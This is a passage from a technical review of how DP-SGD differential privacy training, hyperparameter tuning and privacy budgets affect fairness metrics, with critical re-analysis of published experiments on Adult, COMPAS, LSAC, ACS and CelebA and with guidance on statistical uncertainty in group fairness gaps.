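Santana de Oliveira and colleagues hypothesize that clipping and noise may keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. They also note that the tuned model often has a higher rate of positive predictions for disadvantaged groups. Among American Indian men in ACS Employment, for instance, the share predicted to have a job rose from 29% to 57%. But the false positive rate in this group also rose, from 7% to 33%, so a higher rate of positive predictions is weak evidence of a better model.

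### What tuning changed

If reusing settings causes the unfairness and tuning fixes it, the untuned private model should have larger gaps than the baseline, and tuning should remove that difference. Demelius and colleagues tested both predictions by running significance tests on the published averages and standard deviations. The table shows the counts of their results for the four gaps on each dataset.

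| Dataset | Gaps significantly larger in the untuned private model than in the baseline | Gaps that tuning significantly reduced |
|---|---|---|
| ACS Income | 4 | 4 |
| ACS Employment | 0 | 4 |
| Adult | 2 | 1 |
| LSAC | 1 | 1 |
| COMPAS | 0 | 1 |
| Total, out of 20 | 7 | 11 |

ACS Income is the only dataset where the untuned model had larger gaps than the baseline and tuning reduced them. On ACS Employment, tuning reduced all four gaps, although the untuned model had not made any of them significantly larger. On Adult, the untuned model had a larger AUC gap than the baseline, and tuning did not significantly reduce it.

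The untuned model's AUC on COMPAS is 0.53, little better than chance, so the zero for COMPAS is not a good result. The model's demographic parity gap was 33 points, compared with the baseline's 51, and rose to 37 points after tuning restored its ability to predict.

In the re-analysis, Demelius and colleagues count the tuned model's predictive parity gap on ACS Income as similar to or better than the baseline's, which is doubtful. Their verdict is consistent with a test that assumes five runs per model, the number in their own experiments. But Santana de Oliveira and colleagues report ten runs, and with ten the tuned model is significantly worse under the same test. Neither version of the test accounts for the different test sets.

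Demelius and colleagues also ran new experiments that gave tuned and untuned private models the same privacy budget. They again found that tuning reliably improved performance but not fairness. They still recommend tuning under DP-SGD because reusing settings from non-private models gives less predictable results.

Reusing the baseline's settings for the private model shows what happens when a developer adds DP-SGD to an existing system and changes nothing else. Tuning each model separately better reflects the choice an organization faces when deciding whether to deploy a private model, so it should usually provide the main result. Both models should then get a similar hyperparameter search, with the best settings chosen by the same criterion, because a developer could otherwise make privacy look harmless by tuning the baseline poorly.

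### The privacy cost of tuning

Tuning on private data can reveal something about that data, even if the developer publishes only the chosen settings. Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, demonstrate this on 40 artificial data points with a simple classifier whose only hyperparameter is a penalty for misclassified points. On the original data, raising the penalty lowers accuracy, but after they add eight outliers, a penalty of about 8 works best. Someone who learns which penalty the developer chose can therefore tell whether the outliers were in the data. The example is contrived and needs eight unusual records instead of one, but it shows that tuning can't be assumed to preserve privacy.

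This also affects the untuned private model. Its settings came from a non-private search over the same kind of sensitive records, so its privacy budget of 27 covers the training run but not the choice of settings. A lender that adds DP-SGD to its existing model has the same problem.

If every trial run is itself private, the developer can bound the total cost. The simplest way is addition: ten runs at ε = 1 cost at most 10. Papernot and Steinke show that this bound can't be improved in general when the number of runs is fixed. They get a much better one by making the number random:

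1. Draw the number of runs from a chosen probability distribution.
2. In each run, pick the settings at random and train a private model.
3. Release only the best model.

When the number of tuning runs is random, an observer who sees a good model doesn't know how many attempts it took. If each run satisfies differential privacy with budget ε and δ = 0, the total budget is 3ε when the number of runs follows a geometric distribution and 2ε when it follows a logarithmic one. These totals don't depend on the expected number of runs. DP-SGD has a positive δ and needs a more complicated analysis, in which the total grows slowly with the expected number of runs. Papernot and Steinke conclude that tuning may double or even triple ε.

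Santana de Oliveira and colleagues take the 2 in their sum of 27 from one of these theorems. But the theorem requires the number of runs to be drawn from a Poisson distribution, and the study describes an exhaustive search through a fixed grid. For 864 combinations, each with a privacy loss of 20, simple addition gives 17,280 for the search and 17,285 with the final run, which is too large to be a meaningful guarantee. If a random search doubled or tripled the privacy loss of 20 for one cross-validated combination, the total would be only about 45 to 65 after the final run.

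The sum leaves out two smaller sources of privacy loss. First, each record is also used to score models in the fifth part of the cross-validation. Second, the δ terms add up across runs. Every run uses δ = 1/N, where N is the number of training records, so the four cross-validation runs and the final one already give 5/N, above the usual limit of 1/N. The researchers call their estimate of 27 conservative, but it looks too low.

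The error changes the privacy guarantee that an evaluator can state beside the fairness gaps, but not the gaps, which were measured on models whose final training used ε = 5. The actual leakage is probably much smaller than the worst-case bound. Demelius and colleagues cite experiments in which tuning revealed hardly anything in practical settings, where the attacker doesn't control steps such as validation. But an organization that relies on those experiments should say so, and not present the budget of one run as a guarantee for the whole procedure.

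Most researchers ignore the privacy loss from tuning, according to *DC-SGD* (2025), which proposes a method that adjusts the clipping norm during training and so leaves fewer settings to search. As a workable compromise, Papernot and Steinke suggest stating one guarantee for the final training run and another that includes the tuning. An evaluation should also give the number of settings tried, because readers need it to check the second guarantee.

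Researchers have found ways to reduce the privacy loss from tuning. Koskela and Kulkarni (2023), in *Practical Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling*, tune on a random subset of the data and extrapolate the best settings to the full dataset. In their experiments, this gave a better balance of privacy and performance than Papernot and Steinke's method, and it takes less computing. Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee*, look for the smallest budget that achieves a required level of performance. Their method at most doubles the original budget, and choosing the settings, including ε itself, adds no further privacy loss.

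Two models with the same formal privacy budget may not protect people equally well in practice. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) reports that the usual advice for tuning DP-SGD (larger batches, higher learning rates and more steps) improves performance at a fixed ε but weakens privacy as measured on the trained model. A tuned model may therefore match the baseline's fairness partly because it protects privacy less, a difference that ε doesn't show.

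### Testing several privacy budgets

Santana de Oliveira and colleagues trained the tuned model at a single budget in their main experiments, so those experiments can't show whether its gaps would grow under stronger privacy. In *FAIRPLAI*, Sanchez, Lopez and colleagues (2025) tested budgets of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 10. Their system trains many models with different levels of accuracy, privacy and fairness, and lets decision-makers choose between them. The private models include logistic regression, random forests and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier. The researchers repeated each private experiment ten times on five datasets.

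On COMPAS, the demographic parity gap was 24 points at the strictest budget (ε = 0.1) and 7 at the loosest (ε = 10). On data about Portuguese school students, it fell from 10 points to 2 as privacy weakened. On Adult, it stayed between 16 and 22 points, and on data from an AIDS drug trial, it rose and fell with no clear trend. A team that tested COMPAS only at ε = 10 would report less than a third of the gap at ε = 0.1.

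Sanchez and colleagues' figures for COMPAS and the school students show disparities growing as privacy gets stronger, although they summarize their results as showing that disparities shrink on average. They measured the ratio and the difference of acceptance rates, equalized odds and equal opportunity, but they report how the gap changes with the privacy budget only for demographic parity. They did not measure predictive parity, so their experiments can't reveal the kind of disagreement found on LSAC.

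Their comparison also lacks a consistent baseline. Accuracy on COMPAS rises from 81% to 86% across the private budgets, but the non-private COMPAS model in another of their experiments reaches only 76%. Noise is very unlikely to add 10 points of accuracy, so something besides privacy must differ between the experiments. The accuracies for Adult conflict as well. For the school students, accuracy peaks at 68% at ε = 1 and drops to 49% at ε = 10, even though the model has the least noise at ε = 10. The demographic parity gap at that budget is 2 points, which may be small only because the model has learned very little.

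A more useful test would cover a range of privacy budgets, with the non-private baseline at the end, and would use the same test set and report every chosen metric at each budget. The developer should also retune at each budget, because the best settings depend on the amount of noise. The lender would learn more from testing at ε = 1, 3 and 8 than at 8 alone, provided that it counts the privacy loss from the additional runs on its data or does those runs on data that need no protection.

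### Starting from a pretrained model

The choice of baseline also matters when a developer starts with a model already trained on public data and uses DP-SGD only for fine-tuning, which continues the training on private records. Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) did this for chest X-rays in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*. They pretrained a network with 72 million parameters on 14 million ordinary photographs, then fine-tuned it on two X-ray collections. Their non-private baseline was the same pretrained network fine-tuned without clipping or noise, so pretraining helped both models.

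| X-ray collection | Images | Non-private AUC | AUC at ε = 8 | AUC at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 224,000 | 90.0% | 89.2% | 86.3% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,000 | 81.1% | 79.5% | 76.4% |

The private and non-private models needed different training. On both collections, the private model took 188 steps at ε = 0.5 and 3,000 at ε = 8. The baseline used much smaller batches, and it took 2,000 steps because it overfit when trained longer. At ε = 8, the private model processed about six times as many images as the baseline. Training both models with the same number of steps and the same batch size would have made one of them worse for reasons unrelated to privacy.

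Berrada and colleagues measured fairness by AUC disparity, the AUC for all patients minus the AUC for one group. They calculated it for groups defined by age, sex, race and type of insurance, and for some combinations of these. Averaged over 20 training runs at ε = 8, disparities on MIMIC-CXR were not systematically larger in the private model than in the baseline. Disparities for small groups varied more, in both directions. The pattern was similar on CheXpert and at stricter privacy budgets. The researchers suspect that earlier studies found large disparities because the private models in those studies were inaccurate, which agrees with Santana de Oliveira and colleagues' argument for tuning.

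AUC disparity compares a group's AUC with the AUC for all patients, so it can differ from the AUC gap between groups. The AUC for all patients also depends on how sick patients in one group score against healthy patients in another. Suppose two groups are the same size, with 50% of patients sick in the first and 30% in the second. A model gives everyone in the first group the same high score and everyone in the second the same low score. Each group has an AUC of 0.50 because the scores don't separate sick from healthy patients within it, but the AUC across all patients is about 0.60. Both groups then have a disparity of about 10 points, although the AUC gap between them is zero.

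Berrada and colleagues chose AUC because true positive rates and underdiagnosis rates require a cut-off, and they wanted to isolate the effect of training. Their results therefore don't show whether the private model would miss more sick patients in one group than in another once a hospital sets a cut-off. They say medical evaluations should consider several fairness metrics together, and they advise practitioners to check for disparities in their own applications.

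Their privacy guarantees cover the X-rays used for fine-tuning, but not the photographs used for pretraining. Each stated ε also accounts for only a single training run, not the privacy loss from choosing its settings.

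## Reading the results when the metrics disagree

The COMPAS results of Demelius and colleagues come from a larger set of experiments on six datasets. The researchers measured several fairness gaps on the same models, so readers can check what an evaluator using only one metric would have concluded.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Groups | Base rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | Women, men | 12%, 31% |
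| LSAC | Passing the bar exam | Women, men | 80%, 80% |
| COMPAS | Re-arrest | Women, men | 39%, 50% |
| ACSEmployment | Having a job | People with and without vision difficulty | Unclear |
| CelebA | Whether a celebrity photo shows a man | People with and without glasses | 80%, 39% |
| MNIST | Which digit an image shows | Images of "8" and of "2" | Not applicable |

The published base rates for ACSEmployment, 99% and 96%, cannot be right, because only about half the people in the dataset have a job. For MNIST, the experimenters removed about 90% of the training images of the digit 8. The digits stand in for groups, so demographic parity and equalized odds don't apply.

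Demelius and colleagues searched over the learning rate, batch size, number of passes through the data, activation function and optimizer. There were 128 combinations for the non-private baseline and 384 for DP-SGD, which also needs a clipping norm. They tried all of them on Adult, LSAC and COMPAS. On the other three datasets, they tried 50 random combinations for the baseline and 150 for DP-SGD. They chose the best settings by cross-validation and measured the gaps on separate test data, averaging over five training runs. Every private model had a privacy budget of ε = 5, which covers one training run but not the privacy loss from tuning.

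They did all this three times, choosing settings once by accuracy, once by AUC and once by AUC-PR. As with COMPAS, the untuned private model reuses the baseline's settings except for the clipping norm, which is the best of three values.

### What DP-SGD changed

The table shows the change from the baseline to the untuned private model, with settings chosen by accuracy. Overall accuracy is in percent and gaps are in points. An upward arrow marks a gap that grew by a statistically significant amount.

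| Dataset | Overall accuracy | Accuracy gap | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Predictive parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 85.6 → 84.9 | 11.3 → 12.0 ↑ | 17.1 → 18.3 ↑ | 6.6 → 8.2 ↑ | 2.1 → 1.3 |
| LSAC | 85.8 → 82.4 | 2.0 → 2.2 | 0.3 → 0.2 | 4.1 → 0.6 | 2.4 → 2.3 |
| ACSEmployment | 83.3 → 83.2 | 0.8 → 0.5 | 38.5 → 41.4 ↑ | 41.8 → 47.7 ↑ | 18.3 → 18.1 |
| CelebA | 96.1 → 93.8 | 5.4 → 9.1 ↑ | 39.9 → 39.1 | 17.1 → 26.9 ↑ | 1.2 → 1.0 |
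| MNIST | 97.8 → 89.8 | 8.8 → 33.4 ↑ | – | – | 3.2 → 5.5 ↑ |

DP-SGD significantly worsened the accuracy gap on four of six datasets, including COMPAS, where it was the only gap that grew. It worsened equalized odds on three of five datasets and demographic parity on two of five. The predictive parity gap grew significantly only on MNIST, where the groups compared are not groups of people.

### Two opposite mistakes

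On ACSEmployment, an evaluator who measured only accuracy would miss that the private model is less fair than the baseline on two other metrics. The private model is almost as accurate as the baseline, and its accuracy gap is slightly smaller. But the gap in acceptance rates (the shares predicted to have a job) between people with and without vision difficulty grew by 3 points, and the equalized odds gap grew by 6 points.

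As with the lender, new false negatives and avoided false positives can offset each other. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people with vision difficulty have a job. If the true positive rate falls by 6 points and the false positive rate by 1.5, accuracy stays the same but the acceptance rate drops by 2.4 points. Changes of the size seen on ACSEmployment can therefore occur without any change in accuracy.

An evaluator who looked only at demographic parity for the CelebA model would make the opposite mistake, because that gap shrank slightly while the accuracy gap grew by 4 points and the equalized odds gap by 10. The demographic parity gap is also not very informative here. Four in five of the people with glasses are men, compared with two in five of those without, so even a perfectly accurate model would have a gap of about 41 points.

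The published CelebA figures are enough to identify which error is responsible. The private model misclassifies about 15% of people with glasses. If the 27-point equalized odds gap came from failing to recognize men, the model would misclassify at least 27% of men with glasses, and therefore more than 20% of everyone with glasses. So the gap must come from women with glasses whom the model labels as men. Solving for the individual error rates gives a rough estimate that the private model mislabels 31% of women with glasses, compared with 20% for the baseline.

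The model also misses more of the men with glasses, about 10% instead of 6%. Among 100 people with glasses, it labels about two more women as men and about three fewer men as men, so the acceptance rate hardly changes. (The estimates assume that the test photos have the same mix of people as the whole collection.)

### Equal base rates on LSAC

On LSAC, no gap grew significantly in the accuracy-selected comparison. Women and men pass the bar exam at nearly the same rate, so the metrics don't have to conflict. The baseline's demographic parity gap is 0.3 points on LSAC and 17 points on Adult, where base rates differ by 19 points.

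Equal base rates also make it harder to notice when a model is losing its ability to predict. If two groups have the same base rate, a model that passes everyone has a gap of zero on all four metrics. The private LSAC model does not pass everyone, but its accuracy of 82.4% is close to the 80% it would get by doing so. Its AUC is 72%, down from 83% for the baseline, the largest fall on any of the six datasets. The drop in the equalized odds gap from 4.1 points to 0.6 is therefore poor evidence that privacy made the model fairer.

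The published summary marks only significant deterioration, so LSAC gets a dash for equalized odds, the same mark it would get if the gap had not changed.

### How much depends on the settings

The ACSEmployment results reverse if the untuned model uses the worst of the three clipping norms instead of the best.

| Measure | Baseline | Private, best clipping norm | Private, worst clipping norm |
|---|---|---|---|
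| Overall accuracy | 83.3% | 83.2% | 66.3% |
| Accuracy gap | 0.8 | 0.5 | 8.8 |
| Demographic parity gap | 38.5 | 41.4 | 16.9 |
| Equalized odds gap | 41.8 | 47.7 | 14.0 |
| Predictive parity gap | 18.3 | 18.1 | 28.9 |

With the best clipping norm, privacy significantly worsens demographic parity and equalized odds. With the worst norm, it significantly worsens the accuracy gap and predictive parity instead, and the gaps in demographic parity and equalized odds fall by more than half. Demelius and colleagues write that their conclusions also hold for the worst clipping norms. That is true of their general conclusion that harm on one metric doesn't imply harm on another, but for this dataset, the two norms lead to opposite conclusions on every metric.

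The results also depend on the measure used to choose the settings. On Adult, three gaps grew significantly when the settings were chosen by accuracy. In an otherwise identical comparison with settings chosen by AUC, no gap grew significantly, and the equalized odds gap fell from 7.6 points to 7.0.

Gaps in performance also depend on the performance measure used. On ACSEmployment, the accuracy gap did not grow, but the AUC gap rose from 3.5 points to 4.5 and the AUC-PR gap from 28.8 to 33.2. The same settings happened to score best on accuracy, AUC and AUC-PR, so all three gaps describe the same models. The AUC-PR gap needs particular care because a random ranking gets an AUC-PR about equal to the base rate. Two groups with different base rates can therefore have very different AUC-PR values even if the model ranks people equally well in both.

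### What tuning repaired

Tuning under DP-SGD improved overall performance on every dataset, whether Demelius and colleagues measured it by accuracy, AUC or AUC-PR. It did much less for fairness. Their results contain 65 usable comparisons of fairness gaps across all datasets, metrics and selection rules. DP-SGD without tuning significantly worsened 29 of these gaps, and tuning removed the harm in nine of them. Several comparisons describe the same model, so they are not independent and the counts are only a rough guide.

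On Adult, with settings chosen by accuracy, tuning cut the demographic parity gap from 18.3 points to 16.8 and the equalized odds gap from 8.2 to 6.5, leaving both slightly below the baseline. The accuracy gap fell only from 12.0 points to 11.8 and stayed above the baseline's 11.3. An evaluator could therefore conclude that tuning had solved the problem or that it had barely helped, depending on whether they measured equalized odds or accuracy.

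On ACSEmployment, tuning did not significantly reduce any of the gaps. On MNIST, it raised overall accuracy from 89.8% to 91.9%, but the accuracy gap between the two digits rose from 33.4 points to 36.3, so the gain did not extend to the rare digit. On CelebA, the predictive parity gap rose from 1.0 point to 2.1. That increase is easy to miss because the summary of the tuning results marks only improvements.

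Demelius and colleagues also plotted accuracy and the accuracy gap for every combination of settings they tried. Settings that worked well for the baseline sometimes gave a good private model and sometimes one with much lower accuracy and a larger accuracy gap. The accuracy gap varied less among private models with high accuracy. From this they infer that choosing settings for both fairness and performance would gain little over choosing them for performance alone.

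The plots show only the accuracy gap, so this inference is safe at most for that gap. Even the accuracy gap varies considerably among the best 5% of settings in the paper's own COMPAS example. The inference fails for equalized odds on LSAC, where the tuned private model chosen by accuracy has a gap of 0.5 points and the one chosen by AUC has a gap of 4.7. A developer who cares about equalized odds should therefore compare several of the best settings before picking one, and count the comparison as part of the tuning.

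### A method built for the accuracy gap

Esipova and colleagues nearly preserved the direction of the update with DPSGD-Global-Adapt, a variant of DP-SGD. One step goes as follows.

1. Compute a gradient for each example in the batch, as in DP-SGD.
2. Multiply every gradient of length up to $Z$ by the same factor, $C/Z$, where $C$ is the clipping norm and $Z$ is a larger limit.
3. Clip any gradient longer than $Z$ to length $C$.
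4. Add noise scaled to $C$ and update the model.
5. Count the gradients longer than $\tau Z$, where $\tau$ is a chosen tolerance, and add noise to the count. Raise $Z$ if they make up too large a share of the batch, and otherwise lower it.

In the earlier map example, ordinary clipping with $C=1$ turned a sum of 3 units east and 12 north into 3 east and 1 north. With $Z=12$, the new method divides every gradient by 12, so the sum becomes 0.25 units east and 1 north, which keeps the original direction. The step is about a third as long as the clipped one but has the same amount of noise. A higher learning rate makes up for the shorter step but also magnifies the noise.

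The method doesn't require group labels. Esipova and colleagues tested it on four datasets and judged fairness by accuracy and average loss. On Adult, ordinary DP-SGD reduced accuracy by 6.9 points more for men than for women, and the new method removed this difference. On CelebA, it shrank the difference between people with and without glasses from 6.4 points to 3.6.

Those tests used one fixed choice of settings per method, which may have made DP-SGD look worse than necessary. On Adult, DP-SGD reduced accuracy for men by 10.6 points at ε = 3.4, with a learning rate one-twentieth of the new method's. Demelius and colleagues used a somewhat looser privacy budget on the same dataset and found that even untuned DP-SGD lost less than 1 point of overall accuracy.

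Demelius and colleagues tuned the new method, DPSGD-Global-Adapt, with the same search they used for DP-SGD, and chose the settings for both by accuracy. The table shows the change from tuned DP-SGD to tuned DPSGD-Global-Adapt, with gaps measured in points.

| Dataset | Accuracy gap | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Predictive parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 11.8 → 11.5 | 16.8 → 17.8 | 6.5 → 7.0 | 0.9 → 0.6 |
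| ACSEmployment | 0.7 → 0.4 | 41.0 → 41.4 | 47.6 → 50.1 | 18.3 → 19.0 |
| CelebA | 9.3 → 8.0 | 39.1 → 39.4 | 25.4 → 23.5 | 2.1 → 1.5 |
| MNIST | 36.3 → 25.6 | – | – | 8.6 → 6.0 |

The method is designed to reduce the accuracy gap, and the gap fell on all four datasets. Demelius and colleagues call the change significant only on CelebA and MNIST, although the detailed figures for Adult seem to pass the same test. The demographic parity gap rose slightly on every dataset where it applies, and the equalized odds gap fell only on CelebA.

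They conclude that the method is not a reliable remedy but remains a reasonable alternative because it seldom makes performance or fairness worse. The claim that it seldom makes fairness worse is too generous for equalized odds. Without tuning, the new method had a gap of 51.2 points on ACSEmployment, against 47.7 for DP-SGD and 41.8 for the baseline, and the gap on LSAC rose from 0.6 points to 3.4. The LSAC model had also become better at ranking students, so it may have regained some of the baseline's disparity along with its ability to predict.

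*Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (Zhao, Rehn and colleagues, 2025) describes how an adaptive clipping limit can fail. Suppose a model estimates the average of a set of numbers, 60% near 0 and 40% near 1, and the limit shrinks whenever fewer than half of the gradients exceed it. As the estimate approaches 0, only the minority's gradients are long, so the limit keeps shrinking. Eventually each number moves the estimate by the same tiny amount, so the majority outweighs the minority and the estimate settles at 0 instead of 0.4.

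Their remedy is to put a floor on the limit. On MNIST with few images of an "8" and on a set of clothing photographs, this raised accuracy on the worst class by more than 10 points compared with the version without a floor. That comparison is unfair to Esipova and colleagues, though, because their settings aim for about 10% of gradients above the threshold. With that target, the limit in the example would grow, because 40% of the gradients exceed it. But a group that makes up 1% of the data, like the rare digit, could still lose accuracy.

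### Wording a finding

Each of the statements on the left goes further than the evidence. The versions on the right stay within it.

| Too broad | Supported by the results |
|---|---|
| Differential privacy made the ACSEmployment model less fair. | With settings reused from the most accurate baseline, DP-SGD at ε = 5 widened the equalized odds gap between people with and without vision difficulty from 42 points to 48. The accuracy gap did not grow. |
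| Privacy did not affect fairness on LSAC. | With settings reused from the most accurate baseline, DP-SGD at ε = 5 did not significantly widen any of the four gaps between women and men. Accuracy fell from 86% to 82%, close to the 80% from passing everyone. |
| Tuning makes private models fair. | On Adult at ε = 5, choosing settings by accuracy under DP-SGD brought the demographic parity and equalized odds gaps between women and men back to the baseline's level, but not the accuracy gap. |

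The report of a finding should include the metric, the dataset and its groups, the rule for choosing the settings, and the privacy budget. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov set a good example in the title of their 2019 paper, which limits the claim of disparate impact to "model accuracy". Demelius and colleagues are less careful in their charts, which label a model "fairer" if its accuracy gap is smaller, although the same paper shows that the other gaps may have grown.

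The selection rule should include the clipping norm, given how much it changed on ACSEmployment. A note should say whether the privacy budget covers tuning, which the ε = 5 here does not. Demelius and colleagues also tried budgets of 0.5, 1 and 10 on three of the tabular datasets and saw nothing unexpected, but their detailed results are all for ε = 5, so claims based on those results should be limited to that budget.

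Fairness results should be reported with both the metric and the privacy budget, because the budget that looks fairest can depend on the metric. Naidu (2026), in *Privacy Cost as Equity Input*, found that the demographic parity gap between racial groups on Adult was smallest at ε = 5 and 10, while a measure that weighs each group's acceptance rate against its exposure to privacy attacks was best without differential privacy.

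The experiments also don't support conclusions about differential privacy in general, because they covered only DP-SGD and one variant of it, on fairly small neural networks. The same gaps may not grow when a developer protects the data in another way, such as adding noise to the records before training.

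## Checking whether a measured gap is real

Suppose a model finds 80% of the creditworthy applicants in group a and 60% of those in group b. If the test data include 300 creditworthy applicants from each group, the 20-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. If they include only five from group b, the model found three, and finding one more would have closed the gap. A gap can also depend on the random noise in a single training run or on the cut-off for a positive prediction.

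### How many people each metric counts

Each rate is a share of some number of people $n$. If the true share is $p$ and the test data are a random sample, the measured share has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

The standard error of a measured rate is its typical distance from the true rate. For a true positive rate of 0.8, it is about 0.18 with 5 positive examples and 0.02 with 300. The standard error of a gap between two groups is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The measured gap plus or minus about twice its standard error gives a 95% interval.

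The metrics use different subsets of the people in a test set, so the same test set can measure some gaps much more precisely than others. The table shows this for the lender's private model, which has true positive rates of 70% and 50%.

| Rate | People counted | Number in a and b | Gap in points | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Everyone | 1,000 and 1,000 | 3 | ±3.7 |
| Acceptance rate | Everyone | 1,000 and 1,000 | 23 | ±4.0 |
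| True positive rate | Those who would repay | 500 and 300 | 20 | ±6.9 |
| False positive rate | Those who would default | 500 and 700 | 10 | ±4.2 |
| Precision | Those the model accepts | 450 and 220 | 10 | ±7.3 |

Even with 2,000 applicants, the lender can't tell whether the accuracy gap differs from zero. Measuring equalized odds requires enough positives and negatives in every group. Both counts depend only on the labels, so an evaluator can check them before training. If two groups' true positive rates are near 80%, the lender would need about 1,400 creditworthy applicants in each group to measure the gap to within 3 points.

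Precision is harder to plan for because its $n$ is the number of people the model accepts, which depends on the model. In group b, the non-private baseline accepts 380 people and the private model only 220, so privacy changes this group's precision and also makes the estimate less certain.

Testing both models on the same people reduces the margin of error on the change between them, because much of the sampling error cancels out. The lender's true positive rate gap grew from 0 to 20 points. The margin of error on that change would be about 9 points with separate test sets of this size, but it is about 6 with one shared test set, provided the private model accepts no creditworthy applicant whom the baseline refused.

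### Why the largest gap is usually too large

With many groups, evaluators often report the highest rate minus the lowest. Sampling error inflates this difference, because the highest measured rate tends to be an overestimate and the lowest an underestimate.

If a model has a true positive rate of 80% in each of ten groups, and each group has 50 positives, each measured rate has a standard error of 5.7 points. The expected distance between the highest and lowest of ten such measurements is about 3.1 standard errors, so the expected gap is about 17 points even though the underlying rates are equal. With two groups, the expected gap would be about 6 points.

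The bias also changes with the model. If privacy lowers the true positive rate to 50% in all ten groups, the standard error rises to 7.1 points and the expected gap to 22. The gap appears to grow by more than 4 points even though every group lost the same amount. Averaging over several training runs doesn't remove the bias if the test data stay the same.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, simulated six ways of summarizing differences between groups, including the largest gap, the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest, and the variance. All six overstated the true differences. For the variance of the measured rates, the size of the error has a simple formula:

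$$\mathbb{E}[\text{measured variance}]=\text{true variance}+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2 ,$$

where $K$ is the number of groups and $\sigma_k$ the standard error for group $k$. An evaluator can therefore estimate the last term and subtract it. If the ten measured rates have a standard deviation of 6 points, their variance is 0.0036. Sampling error accounts for 0.0032 of that, which leaves 0.0004, a true standard deviation of only 2 points.

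A confidence interval needs a second correction. The usual method, the bootstrap, repeatedly draws people from the test data with replacement and recalculates the result each time. Every redraw adds sampling error to what is already in the data. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract nearly twice as much from each recalculated result, and call this the double-corrected estimator. They tested it on 100 simulated groups of 50 people and counted how often a 95% interval contained the true variance.

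| True rates | No correction | One correction | Two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in all groups | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Different | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |

They also trained a non-private model on Adult, the US income data. The uncorrected intervals showed clear differences in true positive rates by race and by age, but the intervals included zero after the double correction. The test data are therefore too small to tell whether the model treats the groups equally. American Indian and Eskimo people make up 0.9% of that test set, roughly 130 people, and most of them are not high earners.

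The corrected variance is a useful check on the largest gap, but it doesn't identify the group that does badly, so readers still need the rate for each group.

### The gap of 0.8000 on Adult

Santana de Oliveira and colleagues report that their tuned private model on Adult has an equalized odds gap and a predictive parity gap of 0.8000 each, with a standard deviation of zero over ten training runs. Two very small groups probably explain why both values are so round. The paper gives the size of each group but not its number of high earners, which must be inferred from the published rates.

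| Group | Women in test data | High earners (inferred) | True positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Eskimo women | 60 | 5 | 0.8000 | 0.8000 |
| Women of "Other" race | 42 | 1 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |

In the first group, an accuracy of 96.67% means 58 correct predictions out of 60, and a true negative rate of 98.18% means 54 out of 55. The group therefore has five high earners, and the model found four of them. It also labelled one low earner positive, so its true positive rate and precision are both 4/5. The same arithmetic gives one high earner in the second group, whom the model missed in every run. The gaps in true positive rate and precision are therefore both 4/5 minus zero.

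The zero spread shows that the ten models treated these few women consistently, not that the rates are precise. The exact 95% interval is 28% to 99% for four out of five, and 0% to 97.5% for none out of one. If the model had found the one high-earning woman in the "Other" group, her group's true positive rate would have gone from the lowest to the highest. The equalized odds gap would still be about 74 points, because men of "Other" race have a rate of only 26%.

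Another problem with the predictive parity gap is that precision was undefined in runs where a model labelled no women in the "Other" group positive. The private model labelled an average of 0.9 of these women positive per run, so it must have labelled none in at least one run. The published rates imply that the non-private baseline labelled none in nine of the ten runs. The researchers' software seems to have recorded the undefined values as zero.

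The predictive parity gap on Adult fell from 94 points to 80, but this apparent improvement probably occurred because the private model did worse for the group with the highest precision, American Indian and Eskimo women. The baseline's gap equals its precision for these women, down to the standard deviation. Their precision fell because the private model made one false positive among them in every run, whereas the baseline made about one every three runs.

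The gaps are smaller among the larger groups. Five groups appear to have more than 30 high earners each in the test data, and their average true positive rates range from 48% to 63% for the baseline and from 49% to 60% for the private model. Even among these five, the lowest baseline rate, for black women, is based on only about 32 high earners. Dropping the small groups altogether would be a poor solution because, as Lum and colleagues warn, it could further marginalize people who are already marginalized. Reporting the counts and intervals keeps these groups in the evaluation and shows how uncertain their results are.

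### Significance tests on five runs

Demelius and colleagues use a one-sided Welch's t-test to decide whether DP-SGD made a gap worse. The test divides the difference between two averages by a standard error calculated from the spread across five runs of each model. They call a result significant if a difference at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time without a real effect.

They don't correct for the number of tests, because they consider such corrections too conservative and likely to hide meaningful effects. This is defensible when screening for harm, where missing a real problem can be worse than a false alarm. But if privacy had no effect at all, about three of their 65 comparisons of fairness gaps would be significant by chance.

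Of the 65 comparisons, 29 are statistically significant, so chance can't explain the overall pattern. Identical figures in the detailed results indicate that 15 of the 65 repeat a comparison of the same models. Without the repeats, 24 of 50 are significant, while chance alone would produce two or three.

Individual results are less secure. The strictest common correction divides the 5% limit by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.08%. With settings chosen by accuracy, ten gaps grew significantly, and recalculating them from the published averages leaves five below the stricter limit:

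- the accuracy gap on COMPAS, CelebA and MNIST
- the equalized odds gap on CelebA
- the demographic parity gap on ACSEmployment

None of the three increases on Adult passes this check. They may well be real, but anyone who wants to rely on one should repeat the experiment with more runs.

Five runs also make it easy to miss a real change. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) gives a rule of thumb that an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two training methods takes about $16/d^2$ runs, where $d$ is the difference divided by the standard deviation between runs. By this rule, five runs are enough only for differences of at least about 1.8 standard deviations. On COMPAS, with settings chosen by AUC, the predictive parity gap rose from 7.9 points to 9.7. Detecting a change of that size would take about 44 runs, so the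 lack of a significant result is very weak evidence that privacy did no harm.

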